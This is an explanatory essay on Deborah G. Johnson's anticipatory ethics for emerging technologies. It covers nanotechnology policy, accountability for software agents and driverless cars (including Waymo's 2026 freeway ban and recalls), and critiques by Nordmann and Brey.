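# Deborah G. Johnson's anticipatory ethics for emerging technologies

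## How can ethics shape a technology that is still being made?

Anticipatory ethics is ethical analysis that aims to influence how a new technology develops, so it begins while engineers, funders and regulators are still deciding what the technology will be. The term in this sense comes from Deborah G. Johnson, a philosopher of computing and engineering at the University of Virginia. In *Computer systems* (2006), she argued that computer systems are moral entities because people build purposes into them, but not moral agents because they cannot form an intention to act. She concluded that moral judgment should cover the designer and the machine as well as the user. She made the case for early ethical analysis using nanotechnology in 2007, extended it in 2011 to software agents (programs that perform tasks for people without being directly controlled at each step), and drew up recommendations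 with Merel Noorman in 2014.

Johnson gave her definition in a short 2010 article in *Trends in Biotechnology*. She argues there that scientists negotiate with moral ideas throughout their work, as informed consent shows. She rejects the familiar picture of ethics as a line that science must not cross, which makes everything short of the line look purely technical. A doctor who wants to try a drug on volunteers has to explain the risks and get their agreement. That duty affects whom the doctor can recruit, what the volunteers are told beforehand and what happens when one of them wants to leave, so it is part of how the experiment works. If moral ideas are already in the laboratory, people can't keep ethics out and can only choose whether to examine those ideas early and deliberately or follow them out of habit.

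Much of computer ethics had responded to technologies already in use. In 1985, the philosopher James Moor argued that computers let people do new things for which there are at first no rules, a gap Moor called a policy vacuum, and that ethicists should help to fill it. Johnson and Miller illustrate the idea with the first hackers in *Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics*, the opening chapter of the fourth edition of Johnson's textbook. Once people could reach a mainframe computer from a distance, some of them began copying the files on it. No law addressed whether this was theft, when the files stayed where they were, or trespass, when the hacker was nowhere near the building.

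Johnson and Miller find Moor's account useful, but they complain that it covers a technology only at the moment it arrives. It encourages people to imagine that devices leave the laboratory finished and that society can then accept or reject them. An ethicist who thinks this way overlooks the design stage, when the device could still become something different.

### What Congress asked for

Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, gave Johnson an example of a technology at that earlier stage. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), Public Law 108-153, set up a national research programme in the United States. One of the programme's eleven listed activities is to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns "are considered during the development of nanotechnology". Congress named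 two such concerns, the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and its use in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The clause remains in the Act as amended through December 2022.

Congress required the programme to fund research on societal concerns and spread the results, and required its research centres to include activities that address those concerns. The programme must also integrate the research on society with the technical research "insofar as possible", and bring in the public through citizens' panels and similar meetings.

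Johnson's essay *Ethics and technology 'in the making'* (2007), published in the first issue of *NanoEthics*, begins with a review of these passages. She then asks what nanoethics can and should aim to achieve. This was difficult to answer because nanotechnology's design, uses and meaning were not yet settled, so an ethicist had no finished product to judge. (Alfred Nordmann raised a separate worry in the same issue, about whether anyone can know enough about such a technology to guide it.) Johnson answers by turning to science and technology studies, or STS, the field that studies how science and technology shape society and how society shapes them. She takes three claims from it, which she and Miller also defend in the textbook, with everyday examples of each.

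### Three claims about technology

Johnson starts from the idea that technology is contingent. Its form depends on many people's decisions, so it could have turned out differently. Technological determinists hold instead that technology develops by its own logic, one invention leading to the next, and that once a society adopts a technology, that technology determines what kind of society it will be. Johnson and Miller reject the first belief outright. They point out that cars are designed as they are partly because regulators set standards for safety and fuel use. Nanotechnology owes a good deal to the National Science Foundation, the US agency for basic research. The agency receives far more funding requests than it can grant, and it chose to invest heavily in this field. Nature limits what engineers can build, but within those limits they have more than one option, and funders, lawmakers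 and customers all influence which one they build.

Johnson and Miller are more careful about the other half of determinism, the claim that technology determines society. They agree that technology shapes society and object only to the word "determines", since users push back. When Facebook began alerting all of a member's friends each time the member added a new one, users complained until the company made the feature optional. Johnson and Miller sensibly stop short of claiming that people can always remake a technology to their liking, which would be hard to reconcile with how difficult some technologies are to change once whole industries depend on them.

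Johnson regards a technology as a sociotechnical system, which means devices or software together with the people, rules and practices that make them work, whereas most people think of a physical object or a piece of code. Johnson and Miller give the example of software that monitors employees at their computers. The code can't monitor anyone until someone markets it, installs it and adapts it to the kind of work in question, and supervisors learn to interpret the data. The company may also have to write a policy and obtain its workers' consent. All of this is part of the monitoring system. Johnson had made the point more provocatively in 2006, when she called the artifact alone an abstraction, because one can consider it on its own only by ignoring everything that gives it a use.

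This changes where an ethicist can look for problems and remedies. In another of the textbook's cases, a nursing home proposes to implant a tracking chip the size of a grain of rice under the skin of a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, and her daughter fears that this would be demeaning. Johnson and Miller argue that the daughter cannot settle the question by thinking about the chip alone. Whether the system demeans her mother depends on how the staff implant the chip, what they do with the data, and whether they spend less time with a patient who is already monitored by a sensor. If the system is demeaning, retraining the staff or changing the procedure may fix the problem without changing the chip. So a person who could not design a chip may still be able to contribute to the design of the technology.

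Johnson's remaining claim is that values enter technology in a variety of ways. Johnson and Miller draw on the political theorist Langdon Winner. Nuclear power needs a hierarchy, with experts at each point and someone in charge, whereas the owner of a windmill can decide alone how to run it. A society that chooses between them is also choosing how to distribute authority. Winner's better-known example is a set of low bridges that the planner Robert Moses built on Long Island, New York, in the 1930s. Buses could not pass under them, and poor people, many of them Black, had no cars and depended on buses to reach the beaches. Other scholars have challenged Winner's account of what Moses intended. Johnson and Miller reply that the effect does not depend on the intention. They argue that low bridges, tall buses and an existing racial hierarchy together kept people out, and that a change in any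 one of them might have let people in.

Commercial aims are a further route. Facebook's Beacon feature told a member's friends what the member had just bought online, and in one story that went round the press it spoiled a man's surprise gift of a ring to his wife. The company wanted advertising revenue and its users wanted some privacy about their shopping. When users protested and Facebook dismantled Beacon, the change in the software was also a change in whose values it served. (Johnson later took up with Mario Verdicchio what it means to embed values in AI.)

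In *Ethics and technology 'in the making'* (2007), Johnson concludes that ethicists can join the many people who give a new technology its "meaning and materiality", or what people take it to be for and what it physically is. She argues that people decide what form a technology takes, so there are decisions for ethicists to influence. Many of these decisions require no training in physics or chemistry, because a technology includes rules and practices as well as devices. The decisions also carry values whether or not anyone has examined them, so an ethicist who examines them is not bringing morality into a neutral activity.

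### From room for influence to influence

The conclusion has to be modest, because contingency shows only that influence is possible, not that ethicists have any. In the textbook's examples, the people who shape a technology have some kind of power, while an ethicist, as such, has only arguments. The National Science Foundation can give or refuse money, regulators have legal authority, and Facebook's users were numerous and the company needed them. The premise that a technology has many makers even counts slightly against Johnson, because the more people help make a technology, the less any one of them is likely to matter.

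Johnson and Miller mention an ethicist, Helen Nissenbaum, who helped create TrackMeNot, a program that protects the privacy of people who search the web with Google. This is a real but limited example of an ethicist designing technology, because Nissenbaum and her colleagues made a separate tool for Google's users, which is much easier than getting Google to change its search engine.

In *Contradictory intent*, Fisher and Mahajan (2006) examined the eleven activities set out in the nanotechnology Act and found that they have conflicting aims. Three are meant to ensure American leadership in nanotechnology, raise the country's industrial competitiveness, and accelerate the spread of nanotechnology into the private sector. The ethics clause calls for reflection during development, which takes time and might well lead to a recommendation to slow down. Congress did not settle which should take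 priority when speed and reflection conflict.

The wording of the ethics clause is not much help either. Fisher and Mahajan observe that the words "considered during" do not specify who should consider societal concerns, how, for what purpose, or with what power to change anything. Scientists, ethicists and citizens could comply by weighing these concerns in order to change what the laboratories do, but some group could also comply by discussing them in a separate building while the laboratories carried on as before.

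The four prescribed means differ a great deal in how much they would let ethics shape the technology. A research programme on ethics could produce many publications with little effect on policy. Activities at a research centre could run alongside the technical work without influencing it. Only the requirement to integrate ethical and technical research, supplemented by public input, would let ethics affect the course of the work. But Congress softened this requirement with the phrase "insofar as possible". Fisher and Mahajan knew of no federal programme that had yet joined the study of societal issues to the "nuts and bolts" of making a technology.

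The Act requires an annual report on spending, including spending on ethics, and asks both an advisory panel and the National Research Council to judge whether the programme is giving societal concerns adequate attention. None of these provisions lets an ethicist stop or redirect a project. Congress also set aside no money for research on societal and ethical implications. Fisher and Mahajan record that the House Science Committee defeated an amendment to reserve at least five percent of the programme's funds for it. Five percent of the roughly $3.7 billion that Congress finally authorised for 2005 to 2008 would have been about $184 million.

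Fisher and Mahajan think the clause could turn out to be a smokescreen for rapid development or the start of a new way of doing research, depending on how the agencies carried it out. They note that the White House science adviser, John Marburger, called the societal provisions "heavy machinery" on the day the Act became law. Their reading of the statute seems fair. But an ethicist whose influence depends on how willing an agency is has a weak position, and nothing in Johnson's three claims strengthens it.

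In her 2010 article Johnson compares the arrangements for nanotechnology with a precedent, the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA. The programme, known as ELSI (ethical, legal and societal implications), was part of the scientific project itself, so ethical study began about as early as it ever has. Fisher and Mahajan report that critics regularly faulted the programme for having no capacity to influence policy. With ELSI in mind, Winner warned the House Science Committee in April 2003 against a nanoethics programme that would make the separation between societal concerns, research and policy permanent. Starting early and being part of the project are therefore not enough unless the people who make the technical decisions have some reason to listen.

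### Co-optation and the question of worth

The obvious remedy is to move ethicists into the laboratories and planning meetings, but Johnson sees risks in this. The first danger she names in *Ethics and technology 'in the making'* is co-optation, in which ethicists who work alongside nanotechnology's engineers and scientists end up serving the engineers' purposes. She calls this danger inseparable from the attempt to have influence. An ethicist in a laboratory needs the goodwill of the people there, learns to see their problems as they do, and may be paid from the same grant. Objections the ethicist would have raised readily from outside start to seem unhelpful, and the ethicist can concede one small point after another without noticing how much they have given up.

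The official reasons for wanting ethics in nanotechnology made the danger greater. Policy makers feared that the public would resist it as it had resisted nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Fisher and Mahajan quote Phillip Bond, the Commerce Department's undersecretary for technology, who told a business audience six days after the Act became law that "as a business proposition" the industry should identify legitimate ethical issues and address them as soon as possible. A company that changes a product because people have good reason to object to it has done what an ethicist would want. But if the aim is to keep the public calm, reassurance without any change in the product will work just as well and will usually be cheaper. An ethicist working on those terms would need a way to tell whether a company was addressing the objections or only reassuring the public, and would need to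 be willing to say so when the answer was unwelcome.

Johnson also warns that ethicists may never ask whether nanotechnology is a worthwhile social investment in the future. She treats this danger as related to co-optation but distinct from it. Even a fully independent ethicist could be right about the safety of nanoparticles, the privacy risks of tiny sensors and the fair distribution of new medicines without asking whether the public money should have gone to something else. Springer, the publisher, opened its press notice for the essay (*Nanoethics*, 2007) by asking whether nanotechnology is a good investment and whether it will solve fundamental social problems.

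The sums were large enough to justify asking whether nanotechnology should be funded. US federal funding for it rose from $116 million in 1997 to $960 million in 2004, according to Fisher and Mahajan. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) puts the total for fiscal years 2001 to 2015 at about $20.9 billion. The National Science Foundation turns down most funding requests, so every grant for nanotechnology is one that another field did not get. A serious answer would have to compare nanotechnology with those other fields, not just list its own benefits and risks.

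Johnson's premise of contingency also applies to whether a technology is developed at all. A technology that could have taken another form could also have come later, on a smaller scale, or not at all, and somebody decided otherwise. But the Act gave ethicists little occasion to raise these alternatives. Congress asked for ethical concerns to be considered during the development of nanotechnology, and so took for granted that the development would go ahead. It also ordered an outside review every three years, which may recommend new goals and changes to the budget, but the reviewers mostly have to assess how well the programme meets its existing goals and how the United States compares with other countries. The programme would be paying most of the people who knew the field best and had a duty to think about its ethics, and few of them could comfortably conclude that it should not exist.

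## Who answers for software agents that act on their own?

Four years after her essay on nanotechnology, Johnson took up the question of who must answer for software agents when they go wrong. Such programs might make financial decisions, control transport or carry out military tasks. Her chapter appeared in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert of Arizona State University.

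### The pacing problem

The collection is about the pacing problem, the tendency of law and ethics to lag behind technological change. In his own chapter, Marchant attributes the lag to decades of exponential growth in computing power and biological knowledge, during which legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react. Lawmakers also tend to write rules as if nothing will change. In one of Marchant's examples, the US Congress tied the requirements for reducing ozone pollution to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Enforcing the old requirements after an update would produce absurd results.

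Most of the remedies Marchant lists would make the law quicker or more flexible. They include faster rule-making, specialised courts and sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a set date so that lawmakers must review it. In the introduction to the collection, Andrew Askland gives a reason for also starting sooner. Once other economic and technical systems depend on a technology, it may be difficult or impossible to change, even if a better version was obviously available during its development.

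Johnson's approach fits Askland's point better than Marchant's list. If moral ideas already help to shape a technology, as she holds, people can examine those ideas before the product is finished, and part of the lag comes from waiting until then. This doesn't make legislatures faster, but the people who build and pay for the technology can start this work before legislatures act.

### The word "autonomous" and the tether

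In *Software Agents, Anticipatory Ethics, and Accountability* (2011), Johnson begins with the word "autonomous", which some commentators had applied to software agents because they seem in various ways to operate independently of human control. She thinks this description is morally problematic and likely to cause legal trouble. Autonomous adults make their own decisions and must answer for them, so people don't usually blame their parents. If a program is called autonomous in the same sense, its designers seem to have as little to answer for as the parents do. But the program can't take on responsibility in their place, at least if Johnson was right in 2006 that computers cannot form an intention to act.

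Calling software agents "autonomous" is also a choice. They were still being developed in 2011, so the word did not describe a settled fact, and people who used it were helping to decide how others would treat the agents. Johnson considers an alternative, a moral ontology (an account of what sort of thing something is for moral purposes) that keeps software agents tied to the people who design and deploy them. On this view, a program's behaviour is still the behaviour of something that particular people built and released, however long it runs without instructions.

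Johnson examines the strengths and weaknesses of the tethering view. The main practical reason she gives for a tether, in her later work, is that it keeps developers under pressure to make their devices safe and reliable. She and Noorman also quote a strong version of the idea from the computer scientists Mamdani and Pitt, who say that an owner need not approve an agent's every action but "assumes responsibility for all possible behavior of an agent" while it acts as the owner's surrogate.

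A critic could object that the tethering view doesn't specify who is responsible for an agent. If a bank buys a trading program, changes its settings and loses its customers' money, both the bank and the programmers have some connection to the loss, and the tethering view alone can't divide the responsibility between them. The critic could also object that responsibility for "all possible behavior" is too demanding when an agent keeps learning after its release, since the owner then has to answer for actions that nobody could have foreseen.

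When Johnson wrote the chapter, courts and lawmakers had done little, and that mostly indirectly, to make anyone accountable when software fails. Her practical proposal is to predict how the law will probably assign liability. She argues that this could, at least in principle, influence the design of computer systems even if the prediction turns out to be wrong. For example, if the makers of the trading program expect courts to hold them liable for its losses, they have a reason to record every trade, cap the sums involved and let a person stop the program. These safeguards remain even if courts later decide that the bank should pay. In a popular article for Reason, Johnson describes the same mechanism more bluntly and credits lawyers, insurers and the media with making the creators of automated tools afraid of liability.

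The argument is sound but incomplete, because a wrong prediction can also make a design worse. Makers who expect their customers to bear the losses may spend less on safeguards and more on the wording of the contract. So it matters who makes the predictions, since companies benefit from predictions that clear them of blame.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that no human can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. He meant machines that learn, which can change their own rules of action while they run. He examined four types of learning system and argued that the original designer loses control over each in a different way. People generally think it unfair to blame someone for what they could not control. Matthias concluded that there is a growing class of machine actions for which "nobody has enough control" to take responsibility,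 and called this the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could justly take the blame, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

Johnson (2014, *Technology with No Human Responsibility*) and Johnson and Noorman (2014, *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*) reply that such a gap, if it ever occurs, will result from human decisions and not from the complexity of the machines. People will understand in general how a learning agent works, even if they can't predict what it will do in a particular situation. They will need to know whether it is reliable and safe enough for its task, and somebody has to judge that before the agent is released.

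Johnson then distinguishes deciding to use an agent that nobody can fully predict or control from deciding to accept that nobody is responsible for it. The idea of a gap treats these as one decision. The first does not commit people to the second, because societies already hold people responsible for things outside their control. Under strict liability, for example, a company must pay for certain harms even if it was not at fault. Other philosophers whom Johnson cites argue that engineers have a professional duty to answer for dangerous products, whether or not they could control them.

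Johnson also objects that Matthias and Sparrow seem to fall into technological determinism by treating fully autonomous machines as inevitable. She worries that talk of an inevitable responsibility gap will make people comfortable with it and distract them from designing machines that keep humans responsible. This is a fair complaint about predictions of inevitability, but Sparrow's argument doesn't need one. He reasons that if nobody can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, armies should not use it, a conclusion that could influence how the technology develops.

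### Blame for a particular harm

Matthias could accept most of Johnson's reply without giving up his own view. His claim was about whether it is fair to hold someone responsible, and the fact that someone chose to deploy a machine does not settle that. A company might test a delivery robot for years, find it safer than the human porters it would work beside, and release it. The robot might then learn a new way of taking a corner and knock a patient down, in circumstances that the tests gave no reason to expect. The company chose to deploy the robot, but its decision was reasonable, and people don't usually blame someone who decides reasonably for a bad result that nobody could have foreseen.

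If the company had skipped the tests or ignored earlier near misses, it would be easy to blame, but then there would have been no responsibility gap. Johnson's reply is therefore most convincing in the cases that worried Matthias least. Strict liability does not close the gap either. It determines who should pay, and it is useful because a court can apply it without finding that anyone did wrong.

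Johnson, however, treats responsibility here as accountability, which is broader than blame. She adopts Bovens's definition, under which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, a court or the public. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Many people are usually involved in making and using a technology, so several of them may have to explain their own part. The robot's makers can therefore be accountable for the patient's fall without being to blame for it. They would have to explain what they tested and why they thought it was enough, and the forum might accept their explanation.

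This answers the fear that nobody will have to answer for learning machines, but it doesn't refute Matthias's narrower point about blame. Johnson and Noorman say openly in a shorter conference paper, *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents*, that they start from human responsibility for machines. Johnson's main argument for keeping that responsibility is that it puts pressure on developers. This is a good reason to make someone answer, but it can't show that the person who answers did anything wrong. She also admits that people might one day choose to stop holding humans responsible, and that the idea of a technology for which no human is responsible is coherent.

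### Four recommendations

Johnson and Noorman presented draft recommendations to experts in robotics, law, philosophy and policy at a University of Virginia workshop in January 2013, then revised them. They address the recommendations to financiers, journalists and policy makers as well as engineers. The recommendations cover artificial agents in general, including robots, and their governing principle is that human beings are responsible for the behaviour of these agents. Johnson and Noorman want people to recognise this publicly because others have suggested that machines could be responsible for themselves.

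They first recommend that people understand an artificial agent as a sociotechnical system, made up of social practices as well as software and hardware. Their example is a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver care from doctors who are elsewhere. Its engineers have to make sure that it meets its specifications and endangers nobody, and its operators have to use it as intended. Others who are easier to overlook also have responsibilities. The hospital has to train the staff who run and maintain the robot, and whoever bought it should have checked that it would not disrupt the hospital's other procedures.

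The second recommendation is to address responsibility early in development. Design decisions can rule out some ways of assigning responsibility later, and a duty that developers take for granted during testing may belong to nobody once the product is in use. Johnson and Noorman give the example of a system that records how a vehicle operates. After an accident, investigators can use the recording to trace the chain of events and help decide who is accountable, which may be impossible if nobody built in the recorder.

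Johnson and Noorman also ask people to say precisely what they mean when they call an agent autonomous. Some computer scientists mean only that it is highly automated. Others mean that it can navigate using an internal model of its surroundings, or that it responds to what its sensors detect. None of these involves free will. A military drone may count as autonomous because it can take off from and land on an aircraft carrier unaided, which is very different from choosing whom to attack. Such a drone may fly itself only in normal conditions, so an operator has to step in when something irregular happens. She can do that only if the designers have made sure she always knows what the drone is doing.

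Finally, Johnson and Noorman recommend focusing on responsibility practices, the shared rules and habits by which a group assigns duties, demands explanations and places blame. New engineers learn some duties from manuals and codes of ethics and others from colleagues, who may reprimand them for neglecting those duties. After a disaster such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the public may demand an explanation from the whole profession. These practices can be unsettled. If a search engine returns pornography for an innocent query, some people will blame the person searching and others the engine's designers or the website's owners. Johnson and Noorman want developers and policy makers to settle these questions while the technology is taking shape, so that responsibility practices are in place by the time it is ready.

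This last recommendation is the most useful of the four, since it turns a philosophical question into a list of arrangements people can make. It is also the least definite, because Johnson and Noorman don't say which arrangements are fair, or who should prevail when a manufacturer and its customers each want the other to be responsible.

### Driverless cars

Johnson and Noorman use driverless cars as an example in both papers. Software takes over the steering and pedals, but people still maintain the software and decide when and where to go. The car's manufacturers, the people who own and deploy it, and the officials who license it all have responsibilities. But debate about how liability law in California and Nevada applied to such cars intensified only after Google had begun testing its own on public roads. By then engineers had decided much of how the cars should behave, and the few earlier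 discussions of responsibility had had little influence on them.

Such cars now carry passengers, and events in November 2026 show who answers for them. The two papers appeared twelve years earlier, so applying their recommendations to these events extends Johnson's work and does not report her own judgment. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, from the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the vehicles behind them.

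Waymo then stopped its freeway rides across the country (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It also issued two recalls on the same day, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, and said that none had caused a collision or an injury. It had corrected the hand-signal fault with new software before it filed that recall. It had no final remedy for the closed-lane fault by 30 November and was keeping its cars off freeways.

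Waymo had to answer through two established practices, licensing and the safety recall. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, explains that the department added a restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. This closely fits Bovens's definition, because a forum demanded an account and imposed a consequence. Carmakers have long used recalls for faulty parts, and Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that Waymo filed both of its recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. Neither practice required anyone to work out whether the software was an agent or which engineer had made the mistake.

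Johnson and Noorman's recommendations draw attention to things that a study of the software alone would miss. Cones, ramp-closure signs and an officer's raised hand belong to a system of rules that human drivers learn, and the cars failed where they depended on that system. The temporary remedy for the closed lanes changes where the cars may go but does not settle how the software will eventually handle a closure. The word "driverless" also needs the kind of qualification that Johnson and Noorman wanted. A closed lane is the sort of irregular condition for which a drone has an operator. A passenger in the back of a taxi cannot take over, so someone has to decide before the car is released who or what will.

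The cars' general safety record doesn't settle this. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's crash rate to be 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. These figures are a good reason to let the cars on the road, but they don't help a construction worker who has relied on a closed lane being empty. They would also make it harder to blame Waymo for a kind of crash nobody had expected.

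By November, however, Waymo could hardly describe a car in a construction zone as unexpected. Its vehicles had driven into active zones on 18 May, and the company had then accepted restrictions and made corrections. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall over the same problem. An engineer may not be able to predict which car will pass which sign, but after the first few cases everyone knows that some car might. Each recorded incident weakens the excuse that the responsibility gap depends on. If a worker had died in November, the repeated failures would have given a court much more to consider than the decision to deploy.

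They would also have raised a question about the Department of Motor Vehicles. On Johnson and Noorman's account, the people who license a driverless car have responsibilities too, and the department had known about the construction zones since May. In November Waymo had to explain itself to the department, but the department also owed an explanation of the terms on which the cars were using freeways again by October.

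## Can ethicists know enough about an unfinished technology to guide it?

California's regulators knew what was wrong with Waymo's cars because the cars had already driven into closed lanes. An ethicist who wants to influence a technology before its release has no such record. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the general problem the dilemma of control. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time they do, change has become slow and expensive.

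The reason is lock-in. A city that has grown up around cars has suburbs that are hard to reach without one, and filling stations, mechanics and traffic laws that are all there because people drive. Changing the car means changing many of these other things too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political cause. Groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it and obstruct control just when experience has shown what kind would help.

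Johnson's claims about technology mostly concern the second half of the dilemma. If technology is contingent, people can change it early, and if it is a sociotechnical system, they can still change its rules and practices late. But neither claim shows what to change, so the lack of knowledge is the harder problem for her. Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to correct instead of trying to predict better. This is sensible, although a designer still has to guess which features people will later want to correct.

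### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, thought many ethicists handled their ignorance badly. In *If and Then*, published in the same issue of *NanoEthics* as Johnson's essay, Nordmann (2007) criticised the habit of arguing from a possible technology to a demand for action now. One of his examples is the defeat of ageing. It is fair to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to killing. Some advocates shorten this to the claim that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder. They drop the "if" and treat a remote possibility as a reason to support a research programme.

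Nordmann found a subtler example in the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Paralysed patients could spell out words on a screen at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits a minute four years later. According to the minutes, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that there was no such trend, because controlling a device by concentrating is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts.

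He calls ethical concern a scarce resource that people waste on incredible futures. While ethicists discussed machines that might read minds, doctors were already treating tremors and depression with brain-stimulating electrodes that can alter a patient's mood. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* gives similar evidence from nanotechnology. In 2002 the chemist Vicki Colvin's team at Rice University found no toxicology studies devoted to synthetic nanomaterials, although the field had more than 12,000 citations a year. Companies were soon selling cosmetics and food containers that used these materials. The federal government, meanwhile, had spent nothing on the molecular machines that excited legislators and futurists.

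This shows that people neglected a present problem, but not that speculation caused the neglect. Philosophers who stop writing about immortality do not start doing toxicology instead. Nordmann's complaint is more convincing about public priorities, since both concerns that Congress singled out in the nanotechnology Act, smarter people and superhuman AI, were futuristic. Armin Grunwald observes that if this line of criticism is correct, large parts of nanoethics are misguided.

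Nordmann misjudged what was incredible in one important case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in 2006 that people should consider the possibility of human-level artificial intelligence by 2050, since nobody could rule it out. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is not a sufficient reason to take it seriously. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's inference, but it has aged badly as advice about where to direct attention, because AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Nordmann offers a better test near the end of the essay, where he asks whether a scenario underlies research that somebody is already funding.

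### Preparing without predicting

In a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann argues that people can prepare for the future without knowing what it will be like. Firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power plant without needing a vision of a future society, because versions of the accident have happened before. Nordmann calls this the future in a trivial sense, meaning only a later moment in the world people already know. It includes important matters such as rising sea levels.

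A non-trivial future is a world that new technology has transformed, and Nordmann thinks the attempt to anticipate such a world is incoherent. Its inhabitants will have absorbed the technology into their lives and changed their values in the process, as many people did after the contraceptive pill. To judge their technology by present values is paternalistic. Nordmann adds that staring at the future can hide what is already happening. Fracking was an old idea, yet it surprised policy makers who expected the next sources of energy to come from the latest science. He also rejects the hope of solving Collingridge's dilemma by finding the right moment to intervene, which he regards as an illusion of control over history. (Seth Lazar, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, draws a less restrictive boundary, the technological horizon.)

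Much of this criticism does not apply to Johnson. *Ethics and technology 'in the making'* is about influencing work already under way, and Nordmann wants ethicists to examine exactly that. He wants them to stop asking what the future will bring and ask why people should now accept a particular promise about it. Johnson did much the same when she asked why anyone should call software agents "autonomous". One of Nordmann's examples of a bad "if and then" is the proposal that, if machines gain more agency, legislators must change the criminal law to hold the machines responsible. Johnson has argued for years against treating such a change as inevitable.

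The charge of paternalism is stronger. Johnson admits that technologies and moral concepts both change, so the idea of responsibility that engineers build into an agent may not be the one its users hold twenty years later. But keeping ethicists out would not protect those users, since somebody would still choose the design with present values in mind. Johnson can also prefer designs that leave later generations a choice. For example, a device that records what a vehicle did is useful to a court whatever theory of responsibility the court holds.

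Nordmann's point about scarce attention is harder for Johnson to answer. In *Software Agents, Anticipatory Ethics, and Accountability*, she says that mistaken anticipation can still improve a design, which makes accuracy less important. That claim doesn't help an ethicist decide which of a hundred possible mistakes deserves a month's work. Her premises explain why ethicists should start early, but she says little about how to choose what to examine.

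### Brey's search for a method

Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente, tried to supply such a procedure. *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) begins with two ways of coping with uncertainty. In the generic approach, ethicists discuss only what is likely to be true of all or most uses of a technology. For example, people knew early on that nuclear energy would produce radioactive waste, whatever kind of reactor they built. In the forecasting approach, ethicists predict particular devices and uses, such as nanoparticles that deliver a drug to one part of the body, and ask what moral problems these would raise.

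The generic approach is safer, but it misses any problem that depends on who uses a device and for what. Brey therefore prefers forecasting, to the extent that forecasts can be reliable. He examined three existing methods and found none fully satisfactory.

Palm and Hansson proposed ethical technology assessment in 2006. Ethicists using it stay in close contact with developers throughout a project and check the technology's expected features against a list of nine issues, including privacy, sustainability and justice. Brey thinks this approach is workable but vague, because Palm and Hansson don't specify in detail what ethicists should find out from developers or how they should analyse it. The list also omits autonomy, human dignity and informed consent.

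Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding instead write techno-ethical scenarios, which follow how a technology and people's moral beliefs change each other. They describe current beliefs and rules, use arguments about earlier technologies to work out the likely controversies, and judge which resolution is most plausible. One of their scenarios traces medical experiments on human beings in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030. Brey objects that this method predicts what people will argue about, while ethicists need to know what people ought to worry about. The public may overlook a serious problem inside a complicated system, or argue over a misunderstanding.

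Brey is right that predicting controversy cannot replace making a moral judgment. But of the three methods, this one best accounts for Johnson's point that moral concepts can change, and Brey's own procedure has no separate step for such changes.

The ETICA project, which studied emerging information technologies, drew its predictions from many government, scientific and company texts, assuming that a large collection would be more reliable than any single study. Its researchers then identified ethical issues, ranked them and made recommendations to policy makers. Brey considers this possibly the most elaborate method available at the time, but he points out that many of the texts were not based on systematic study of the future, and that adding predictions together does not test them. Much of the analysis was also generic, although the project aimed to forecast.

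Brey calls his own method anticipatory technology ethics. It has three levels, which he defines as follows:

| Level | What the ethicist examines | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A collection of related techniques, such as those for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei | Engineers |
| Artifact | A device, system or procedure that people develop from the techniques, such as a reactor or a smoke detector | Existing forecasts, expert panels and, if necessary, new studies |
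| Application | A particular use of the artifact, or a way of setting it up, for a given purpose or group of people | The same kinds of forecast, with the users and setting varied |

At the technology and artifact levels, the ethicist looks for features that are objectionable in themselves, consequences that follow from nearly every use, and serious risks. At the application level, the ethicist considers the purpose of each use, its side effects on users, and its effects on everyone else.

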